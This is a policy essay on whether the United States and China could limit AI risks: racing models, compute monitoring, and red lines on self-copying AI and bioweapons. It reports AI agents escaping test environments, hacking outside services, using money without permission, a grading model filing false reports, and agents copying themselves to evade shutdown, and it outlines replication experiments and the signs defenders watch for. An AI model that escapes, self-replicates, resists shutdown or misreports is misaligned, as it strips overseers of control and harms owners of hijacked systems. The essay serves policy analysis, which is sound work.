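Unlike the players in the game, real governments can choose among many levels of caution, and they choose repeatedly, so each can reward the other's restraint or respond to its cheating. This makes cooperation easier, unless one victory would settle the competition for good. The game also assumes that caution removes all risk, that a disaster would hurt both states equally, and that each government controls its developers. The last assumption is especially doubtful. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that Silicon Valley's leaders often blame China for the race, although their fiercest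 competition seems to come from one another. If she is right, a promise of restraint from Beijing would remove only part of the pressure on American companies.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaces the choice between caution and racing with a sliding scale. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

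Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and teams gain little by skimping on safety.

If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. A small cut in safety makes a team more likely to win, which is worth more when enmity is high, but it also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. The formula balances these two effects, so more enmity or more teams mean less safety.

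The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 1:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every column. In the first game, by contrast, the states already think disaster is much worse than losing, and they race anyway because each racer adds only 10 points of risk. In both models, the belief that matters is how bad a disaster would be compared with a rival's victory. A leader who thinks life under the other side's AI would itself be a catastrophe has little reason to be careful.

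Surprisingly, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Revealing rivals' capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. With enmity at 0.5 in the table, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. But if μ is 2 and enmity is 1, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%, because two teams that discover they are close will both cut corners. An agreement that only tells rivals how far along the others are could therefore make some races more dangerous.

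When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses its safety level according to its lead. At full enmity, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the safety level it allows from 0.3 to 0.6. An American official could take this as a reason to widen the lead over China before slowing down, while a Chinese official could take it as proof that American safety policy requires China to stay behind.

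Armstrong and colleagues chose their assumptions for simplicity, and the percentages are not forecasts. In their model, teams race only once and the winner gets everything. They suggest that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium, but do not model how anyone would enforce such an agreement.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

If beliefs about the risk decide whether governments race, evidence could change their choice. Much more evidence emerged in 2026 than in earlier years. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its internal models had hacked outside sites, according to the Center for American Progress.

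*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks in August on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's internal safety rules. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

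A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached the live internet without permission. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The company resumed on October 1, after fixing and testing the controls.

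By mid-October, OpenAI had publicly reported 19 incidents in which its models took actions their developers had not authorised. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most took place in May or June and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. Some agents had used data or money without permission. In another case, a model that graded other models tried to file false reports about its findings.

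None of this was loss of control in the strict sense, because the company could still stop the systems. Someone who doubts the larger risk can reasonably call the incidents ordinary security failures that engineers found and fixed. The harm was small compared with the disasters cited in arguments for a treaty, so the incidents are little evidence about L. They are better evidence about probability, because several separate safeguards failed within months at one of the world's leading AI companies, and the company sometimes took a long time to notice. A government that had assumed developers would always know when their systems misbehaved should now be less confident of that.

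The disclosures may also persuade a rival more than a government's speech could, because a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures, while a government might exaggerate a danger to slow its competitor. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that honestly showing what American developers have observed is a powerful way to influence China. The Center for American Progress recommended that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and let the Chinese ask questions.

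It is unclear how much the incidents changed minds in government. Bessent ruled out a pause less than two months after the Hugging Face attack. Chinese officials could also conclude that the problem is American carelessness, which would give Washington, but not Beijing, a reason to slow down.

The pauses show that a competitor will sometimes stop without a promise from its rivals, whereas neither state does so in the game when L is 300. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI continued much of its other work during the first one. It also had its own reasons to stop, such as avoiding another attack on someone else's systems. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research in August, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company may accept such costs and delays for two weeks but not for a year.

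### Proposals to slow down together

After the July incidents, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems would soon do most of the work of building their successors, and that progress would then become too fast for people to understand the results. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic said the industry should adopt a verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible, according to the Center for American Progress, but neither company committed to a formal pause under such a scheme.

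*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)* summarises the company's argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, whereas common rules would let each lab know what the others had to do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, so a rule that suited every company might not suit their governments.

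Any such limit needs a measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, and would then set the next level.

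Perplexity tracks general ability, including abilities nobody has thought to test, but the score depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, the small pieces that a model reads. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Its models therefore get lower scores per token and would look closer to the limit than they are. Technicians from two friendly companies could probably correct for this, but rival governments would bargain over each correction, and a dishonest developer could look for a way of measuring that made its model seem further from the limit.

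The companies have not agreed among themselves either. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presenting three proposals to employees in October. It stresses how difficult it will be to get all the leading developers to accept one. An agreement that included only American companies would not answer Bessent's objection.

### Declaring large training runs

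Governments could start by monitoring the computing power that developers use to train models. A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so it is much easier to detect than a change in a model's behaviour. Daley examines a demanding version in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation in advance and let monitors follow it.

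National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records they could not secretly alter. A jointly run technical office would compare those records with lists of chips and other evidence. If something looked wrong, the office could ask for limited access to a site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

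Daley's version gives each country warning of what the other is building but does not cap how capable a model may become, so both can keep building. Each gives up less than it would in a joint slowdown, but both could declare every run, obey every rule and still lose control of a system. A record of how many chips were running would not show whether the developer had contained the model properly. The warning would help prevent a loss of control only if it gave governments time to ask about precautions or arrange a slowdown.

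To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what kind of work they are doing. Daley explains that this information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. It could also reveal how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Patterns of breakdowns would show how reliable the country's computing base is. D could therefore be large even if monitors never asked to see a model.

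He thinks these problems make one another worse. A country that fears espionage will restrict what monitors see, which leaves its rival less certain. Politicians who dislike the agreement can then demand closer monitoring, which makes the first country more afraid. Some researchers have developed methods that reveal less, but they have measured the leakage in only six limited tasks.

The threshold would also become outdated. A more efficient method could produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a developer could split a training run among several companies or countries. Some models now gain abilities by using more computation when they answer a question, without another large training run. Daley defends the threshold as a useful early signal for the near future and accepts that governments would need to keep changing it.

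We can use the game to estimate roughly how good the monitoring would have to be. Suppose both states promise to be cautious, and each will start racing if it catches the other cheating early enough to catch up. With L at 300, a state that cheats gets 60 if undetected and −10 if detected, while an honest state gets 50. Cheating is worse than honesty once the chance of early detection is above one in seven. If L were only 100, the chance would have to be above 60%. Governments that fear a disaster more can therefore rely on weaker monitoring, and might be able to keep some of their secrets.

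But this works only if a state that falls behind can catch up. Daley expects two governments to value advance warning when neither thinks a small lead will last and both want to avoid a sudden, expensive scramble. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the country behind would welcome warning, but the country ahead would have little reason to give it. If the American government expected a lasting advantage, warning China would give China time to respond, and the United States would get less useful information in return. It might still agree if it were unsure of its lead, or if it feared an accident more than it valued surprise.

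Other countries would also have to take part, since many host advanced chips and cloud services. Daley suggests the two sides start by testing monitoring methods together, before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

### Sharing safety methods

Rivals could also try to make racing less dangerous. Tech Policy Press proposes that the United States and China develop shared practices for making AI agents behave as intended and keeping them within safe environments. This would not require either country to train fewer models. They also wouldn't need to inspect each other's data centres, because developers have their own reasons to use methods that work.

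Suppose a shared method halves the risk each racer adds in the game, from 10 percentage points to 5. With L at 300, both states still race, but each now gets 50 − 30 = 20 instead of −10. This gain doesn't require the states to trust each other or change their minds about competition.

The same method could do harm if the states had been cautious to begin with. At L = 500 and the original risk, neither state races and each gets 50. Once the method halves the risk, racing adds an expected loss of 25, less than the gain of 40, so both states race. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%, and each gets nothing on average. Governments don't seem to be holding back that much now, so the first case is probably closer to reality. But a safety method could cancel out its own benefit if it gives leaders the confidence to build something far more dangerous.

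The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their latest research on alignment and control. It argues that keeping a good technique secret only makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable system. It says the United States should publish some methods even if China publishes nothing in return, since Chinese developers might then use them in the open-weight models that people run around the world. This makes sense for methods that only detect or prevent misbehaviour. It makes less sense for methods that also make a model more useful, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, and developers may not know in advance which kind a method will turn out to be.

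OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests a further step: requiring developers to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it. Rival governments could agree on what such a document should cover while each reviewed its own companies. Exchanging only the headings and test methods would reveal little, but it would make cheating easy, because each government would have to take the other's word that the review had been honest. Exchanging the full documents might reveal what each side's best models can do and where the defences are weak.

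Reporting incidents would burden governments even less. In September, OpenAI proposed common measurements and reporting protocols. The Center for American Progress would add an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems, though it admits that hotlines between the two countries have a mixed record. Governments also can't report incidents that their companies haven't noticed or haven't told them about. OpenAI didn't learn of three of the June incidents until August or September, so a warning to Beijing would have been months late.

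## Could rivals draw a line against AI that copies itself?

Autonomous replication is the most concrete part of the loss-of-control problem, and researchers can already test for it. Banning it would still leave each country free to build more capable AI, unlike the joint slowdowns that companies proposed in 2026. Scientists from China and the West have called for such a ban since 2024. Whether governments could accept one depends heavily on its wording.

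### The scientists' red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. One of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.

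The participant list, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, shows that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and the officials responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. But praise at a meeting doesn't commit a government to anything, and the enforcement plan would demand a lot. The signatories wanted countries to register their most advanced models and to pass an international audit of their AI rules before their companies could sell abroad.

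Later meetings covered broader subjects. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes a 2024 statement from Venice that called AI safety a "global public good" and a 2025 meeting in Shanghai about AI systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended.

The idea of a red line against self-replication came up again in September 2025, when campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Hinton, Yao and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The *Global Call* asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but doesn't commit its signatories to any particular ones. The campaign's examples include a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit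 human authorization".

The 2025 text drops "assistance" and requires only permission. Read literally, the Beijing text forbids a system that could set up a copy of itself without human help, even on a person's instructions. Both texts forbid a system that is able to copy itself without permission, even if it never does so.

Both also combine copying with self-improvement, which is much harder to give up. OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher, for example, could help build its own successor. A government might readily accept a limit on unauthorised copying but reject one that also covers self-improvement. Negotiators who want a narrow agreement would do better to leave self-improvement out.

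### How researchers test for it

An AI agent consists of a model's weights, a program that runs them on suitable chips, and a harness, which is a program that lets the model use tools. To copy itself, the agent must get access to a second computer, copy these files to it and start the programs. It must then keep the copy running, which takes money if it rents the computer.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the middle of this process. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), they told agents built on two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the local device. They ran ten trials with each model and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded nine times and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B five times. Neither model refused in any trial. In one of the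 failed trials, the agent shut down the program that ran its own model.

The team chose open-weight models because an agent needs access to its weights to make an independent copy of itself. If an agent used a model on OpenAI's servers, it could copy only its harness, and OpenAI could stop both the original and the copy by switching off the model.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models in a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, and found that 11 could copy themselves. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Some agents also copied themselves during an unrelated task, after coming across signs that people meant to shut them down. But the agents already had access to the second machine, so the main experiments give little evidence of whether they could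 have broken into one or paid for it.

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers more of the process but tests each part separately. Its 20 groups of tasks deal with obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. One task is to pass the identity checks that financial services require. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. Models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep them running. The institute warns that real conditions would be harder.

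Separate scores for each step can make it hard to tell how close a system is to completing the whole process. If copying takes four independent steps and a system succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes all four only 13% of the time. Raising its success rate at each step to 90% increases that to 66%. A country that waited for complete copying to become common before negotiating might therefore get little warning.

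### What the tests found in 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet combine the abilities needed to escape control in real settings. Three months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had combined two of them, hacking and self-replication. Palisade Research told the agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there. When runs in which the model refused are excluded, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a much smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, each succeeded 33% of the time.

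The step-by-step results behind these totals show how suddenly the ability can appear. Opus 4.5 took control of the server in all 37 runs and started the new model in 26, but the model worked in only six. Opus 4.6 was much better at getting the new model to work.

In another experiment, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one instruction. The model copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further help.

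These servers had none of the defences a real company would use, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack. A population of copies grows only if each one makes more than one further copy, on average, before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33%, each copy would need just over three attempts. At 6%, the rate for a larger Qwen model on the third machine in a chain, it would need about 17. The copies would probably have enough time, since each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make and companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder. Finding enough vulnerable machines with suitable chips would be harder, and Air and colleagues did not test this.

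Smaller models could run on more machines. In October, Anthropic reported experiments on whether models could spread through poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. According to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. When Anthropic removed some of the security steps, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence. Anthropic expected small models to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

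Anthropic also expected such systems to spread slowly. A slow infection of smart ovens would not be a catastrophe by itself. The danger would depend on what the copies did and whether anyone could remove them. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that the company advised people to secure their devices but also to prepare for a world where self-copying systems "are here to stay".

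Chinese researchers have studied whether agents make copies when nobody tells them to. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues asked agents to keep an online service available while an automated process kept shutting parts of it down. Of 21 versions tested, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, 18 launched at least one extra copy in some trials. Seven sometimes moved the service to a separate installation, out of reach of the shutdowns. This is weak evidence that the agents wanted to survive, because making more copies was an obvious way to keep the service running. But it shows that an ordinary instruction can lead to copying that the person who wrote it did not intend.

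The Palisade results make it much harder to doubt that AI can copy itself, at least against easy targets. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative", but they had only two studies, which pointed in opposite directions, and they covered only systems available by mid-2025. Negotiators will have to decide without fully realistic evidence, which Uuk and colleagues point out may be impossible to collect responsibly, since nobody should release a self-copying AI onto the internet to see what happens.

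Leading American companies have loosened their own safety rules on replication. Anthropic once planned to require stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously. It weakened that rule in 2024 and dropped it in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI reclassified replication so that it no longer holds up a release. Governments therefore can't simply write the companies' existing limits into a treaty.

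### Banning the ability, the act or the release

A ban on the ability to replicate, as the Beijing scientists proposed, would stop the danger earliest, but it would also forbid a lot of useful software. For example, a company might sell an agent that sets up servers for its customers and starts more copies of itself when demand is high. That agent needs the same skills as one that spreads without permission, so the ban would cover it even if it never made an unwanted copy.

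The ability also seems to come with general competence. In the second Fudan study, only models above a certain score on a broad test of ability succeeded, and those that succeeded tended to be better at reasoning and following instructions. A developer might have to make a model worse at ordinary computer work to comply with a ban, so V, the advantage a state gives up, would be large. The ban would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded. Z.ai, a Chinese company, signed the 2025 call, and a strict ban might now cover its own GLM-5.2 model.

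A ban on the act would leave these skills alone and forbid only unauthorised copying, so it would have to define permission. If a customer asks the server agent to keep a website online, it is unclear whether the customer has approved the tenth copy, or the thousandth. Asking a person about each one would defeat the purpose of the product. A workable rule could let the customer approve copying in advance, with a maximum number of copies, a list of permitted computers and an end date. Some agents in the Shanghai experiment would have broken such a limit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made more than three copies in 80% of its trials.

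Permission from the person running the agent is not enough, however. In the Palisade experiments, a human told the agents to break in and copy a model, so a criminal who gave the same instruction could claim to have provided "explicit human authorization". The rule also needs the consent of whoever owns the computer that receives the copy. But the owner's consent isn't enough either, because an agent that no longer answers to anyone could rent a server from a willing company. Requiring both would give these results:

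| Case | Operator consents | Computer's owner consents | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent adds copies in a customer's cloud account, within an agreed limit | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Agent rents servers after its operator cancels the project | No | Yes | Forbidden |
| Criminal sends an agent to copy itself onto strangers' computers | Yes | No | Forbidden |
| Agent escapes and breaks into other computers | No | No | Forbidden |
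| Army's software restores itself on the army's own computers | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Spy agency sends a self-copying agent into a rival's network | Yes | No | Forbidden |

A rule against AI copying itself without permission would put little burden on ordinary business, because honest companies already need permission to use a computer. But an AI system cannot be punished, and its operator may not have meant it to copy itself. The rule would therefore have to make operators responsible for setting limits on copying and watching for copies outside those limits.

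A third option is to forbid developers from releasing a model that can copy itself unless it has adequate safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own servers could watch for suspicious activity and cut off the customer responsible. The server agent could stay on the market if it had limits and a reliable way to stop all its copies.

This rule is hardest to apply to open-weight models. Users can remove the safeguards, and even unmodified models behave inconsistently. One Qwen model refused 62% of the time on the first machine in a chain, never on the second and 78% of the time on the third. Requiring safeguards that users couldn't remove would in practice ban the release of capable open-weight models. Much of the burden would fall on Chinese companies such as Alibaba, so Beijing might see the rule as an attack on its industry. Exempting open-weight models, however, would leave out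 the models best able to make independent copies.

The best starting point is probably a ban on AI copying itself without both consents, along with a duty on companies to keep control of the models they run themselves. This would do little about criminals using open-weight models, but it would let rivals agree on escaped systems without first settling a dispute over Chinese exports.

### Checking without inspectors

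Rivals can test one another's released models without entering a laboratory. Fudan tested Meta's models, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Palisade tested Alibaba's. Each government could run such tests in private. The damage from inspection, D, would be close to zero, which is unusual for an agreement about advanced technology.

The two countries would still need to agree on a test. When the Fudan researchers began, OpenAI and Google had reported that their own models posed little risk of replication. The Fudan researchers found that weaker models could copy themselves, but they used an easier task and a slightly different harness. A government could choose whichever test suited its companies, so a joint set of tasks would be worth negotiating even before negotiating a rule. Such tests would not cover models that a company or an army had not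 released.

Detecting the copying is harder. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of chips and new model servers as possible signs of replication, but these are also routine in the AI industry. Their agents moved the files in several ways, so defenders could not watch for a single pattern. Cloud companies could check whether a customer had approved new copies, since they know who pays for each machine, but nobody has comparable records for millions of household devices.

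Copies would also cross borders. American and Chinese police could not seize servers in each other's countries, so each country would need the other's help to remove the last copies, even if both had excellent defences at home. This gives governments a practical reason to cooperate even if they do not trust each other's intentions.

### Why a state might want self-copying AI

A state could want an AI system that copies itself. For example, an army might want software that moves to surviving computers after a missile destroys a command centre. A rule requiring both the computer owner's consent and advance approval of the copying would allow this, since the army would own the computers and could give both.

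Shutting the software down is a harder problem. The 2025 campaign also suggests banning any system that people cannot immediately stop if they lose control of it. A commander would want a stop command but would worry that an enemy could steal it or cut the connection. Software that kept running after losing contact would be more useful in a war, though it would also make an accident more dangerous.

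Cyber operations conflict with the rule more directly. Air and colleagues argue that state-aligned hacking groups have reasons to use self-copying agents, including spying, evading sanctions and keeping access to a network after its defenders respond. They infer this from the groups' incentives and do not document a government programme. But self-spreading software has already proven itself as a weapon in the Stuxnet worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. An agent that carried its own model could also make decisions inside a network that has no outside connection.

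For now, a spy agency might decide that using self-copying AI isn't worth the risk. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs powerful chips, so it would be far easier to notice than an ordinary computer worm. The agency could also lose control of the model, which might then spread to the agency's own country. Smaller models would be easier to hide but at least as hard to recall.

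No state wants AI that copies itself without that state's approval, but some may want AI that copies itself without a rival's approval. Governments could probably accept a rule against the first kind without giving up much. They would resist a requirement to get the owner's consent if it applied to their spies, and might ask for an exemption for state operations.

Such an exemption would make the rule easier to sign but harder to enforce. If American engineers found a self-copying Chinese model in a power company's network, they might not be able to tell whether it had escaped or a spy agency had sent it. Beijing could pass off an attack as an accident, or Washington could wrongly suspect an attack after a real escape. The rule could partly address this by requiring each government to help remove self-copying systems from computers on its territory, whatever their origin. A government that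 had suffered a real accident would have good reason to help, while one that had launched an attack would have to end its own operation or explain why it refused.

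## Does the ban on biological weapons carry over to AI that helps make them?

Almost every government has promised never to make biological weapons, whereas no treaty mentions AI that copies itself. An agreement to limit AI that helps make biological weapons could therefore start from a rule that the United States, China and Russia all say they accept. But the rule mainly covers what governments make, and AI may make the greatest difference to people outside government. At least one great power has also secretly broken the rule, and governments have never agreed on a way to check compliance.

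### Why governments gave up biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969, before any treaty required it. He warned of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". An army that releases a contagious disease can't control who catches it, and the disease may reach the army's own soldiers and cities. The disease also takes days to make people ill, so it is little use for stopping an attack.

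Nuclear weapons made the decision easier. The United States could already threaten any enemy with destruction, and it had reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheaper way to do the same. Moral revulsion also mattered, especially after Japan used biological weapons against Chinese civilians in the Second World War. But it had not stopped the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from running their own programmes.

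It is debatable how useless biological weapons really were, because American field trials in the 1960s suggested that they could work. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, whose article CGSR (2026) summarises, find that states have still struggled to turn them into effective military tools and have suffered politically for being linked to them. Cross and Carus expect a few persistent offenders rather than a general arms race. But if AI made the weapons more predictable, some of the reasons for giving them up would weaken.

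### What the treaty forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. It also bans weapons designed to deliver them. Members must destroy any banned items they have or convert them to peaceful use.

The ban therefore depends on purpose. A vaccine company may legally grow a bacterium that a weapons programme may not, and a military laboratory may study a disease to defend against it. This wording covers even germs that nobody had imagined in 1972, but it also means that an inspector cannot prove a violation just by finding a dangerous germ.

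The treaty's main ban does not cover AI models, because they are neither germs nor delivery devices. Another article forbids members to help any state, group of states or international organisation make biological weapons, but it doesn't mention terrorist groups. The closest fit is Article IV, which requires each government to prevent anyone on its territory from making these weapons. A government that knowingly let a company sell weapons advice to terrorists would arguably violate that article. The treaty doesn't specify how much testing a government must require of AI companies, or which questions a model should refuse to answer.

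### The Soviet programme and the failed protocol

The Soviet Union joined the treaty in 1975 and secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that posed as civilian. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed that year to exchange visits with the United States and Britain. The visits covered civilian sites on both sides, but the three governments could not agree on access to military ones, and the process collapsed within a few years.

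Meanwhile, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have made governments declare relevant sites and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence and company secrets at risk. In terms of the inequality, they thought C, the expected loss from undetected cheating, would stay high and D, the damage from inspection, would rise.

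Biodefence secrecy made D especially large. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet-type germ bomb to study how it worked. The government called the work defensive, and it may well have been, but a foreign inspector would have seen a germ bomb. A government that lets inspectors in also risks showing them which attacks it cannot yet defend against.

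*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification of the ban on biological weapons may be impossible, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon.

### Accusations and replies

The US State Department (2025) concluded that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and pointed to expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. Renovations alone don't show what a laboratory is for, but the department may have better evidence that it can't publish.

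The department had "concerns" about China but did not find a current violation. It assessed that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, continued it after joining the treaty in 1984, and never disclosed it. The department also objected to research on marine toxins at Chinese military medical institutions. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military was using AI in such work, but in its published chapter on China, the department judges only that the country can probably use publicly available AI tools for it.

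China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replies that China has always met its obligations and has submitted a report on its biological activities every year since 1989. The State Department accepts that China files the reports but says they leave out the old programme and the toxin research. Because governments write these reports themselves, filing one is weak evidence that a country is meeting its obligations.

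Russia makes accusations of its own. In October 2026, a Russian diplomat told a United Nations committee that laboratories in Ukraine had developed parts of biological weapons with Pentagon support, according to *俄外交部：在五角大楼的支持下 在乌克兰本地研发过生物武器组件* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Fluegel describes Russia's years of claims about these laboratories as disinformation.

RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* reports that in June 2026 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released documents about American funding for more than 120 foreign laboratories. A week later, Russia's Defence Ministry called the documents further evidence of Ukrainian violations, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry drew attention to a map of Ukrainian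 laboratories that studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. But public health laboratories study those diseases too, and American funding is not evidence of a weapons programme.

### Suspicion over laboratory accidents

Governments also suspect one another of hiding accidents in research unrelated to weapons. In his September 2025 speech to the United Nations, Trump blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". The White House had already put up a website promoting the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. China rejects the theory. Its foreign ministry presents the suspected laboratory, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, as a contributor to the convention, citing eight training workshops the institute has run for developing countries.

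In October 2026, the death in Siberia of Daria Shipilova, who had worked at a plague laboratory, caused a similar dispute. The regional governor said inspectors had found that she died of pneumonia (CNA, *Russia denies imposing anti-plague measures after death of worker*, 2026). That finding doesn't rule out plague, since many germs cause pneumonia, including the one that causes plague. *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization wanted to know what had caused the pneumonia and why officials had at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. Russia's anti-plague institutes have helped prevent outbreaks, but they also once supported the Soviet weapons programme.

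The United States formally complained to Russia about its response to a suspected death (ABC News, *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death*, 2026). Three weeks later, Russian officials still had not said what killed the woman (Young, *Russia's plague lab mystery*, 2026). They may have had nothing to hide, but a government that will not explain one death is unlikely to tell a rival promptly that an AI model has helped someone make a dangerous virus.

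### The verification talks of 2026

In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and verification returned to the agenda after two decades. The group decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. It failed to finish in December 2025 and scheduled three more weeks of meetings in 2026.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of August. This agreement is provisional, because delegates can withdraw what they have accepted if the whole text fails. On verification, the draft would only create another working group. Russia and Iran had objected to the overall direction of the talks, and the United States had questioned the words "legally-binding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to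 Keep Up* (2026) adds that members were still divided over export controls. Some want easier access to biological materials and technology, and others want to keep the right to refuse a sale.

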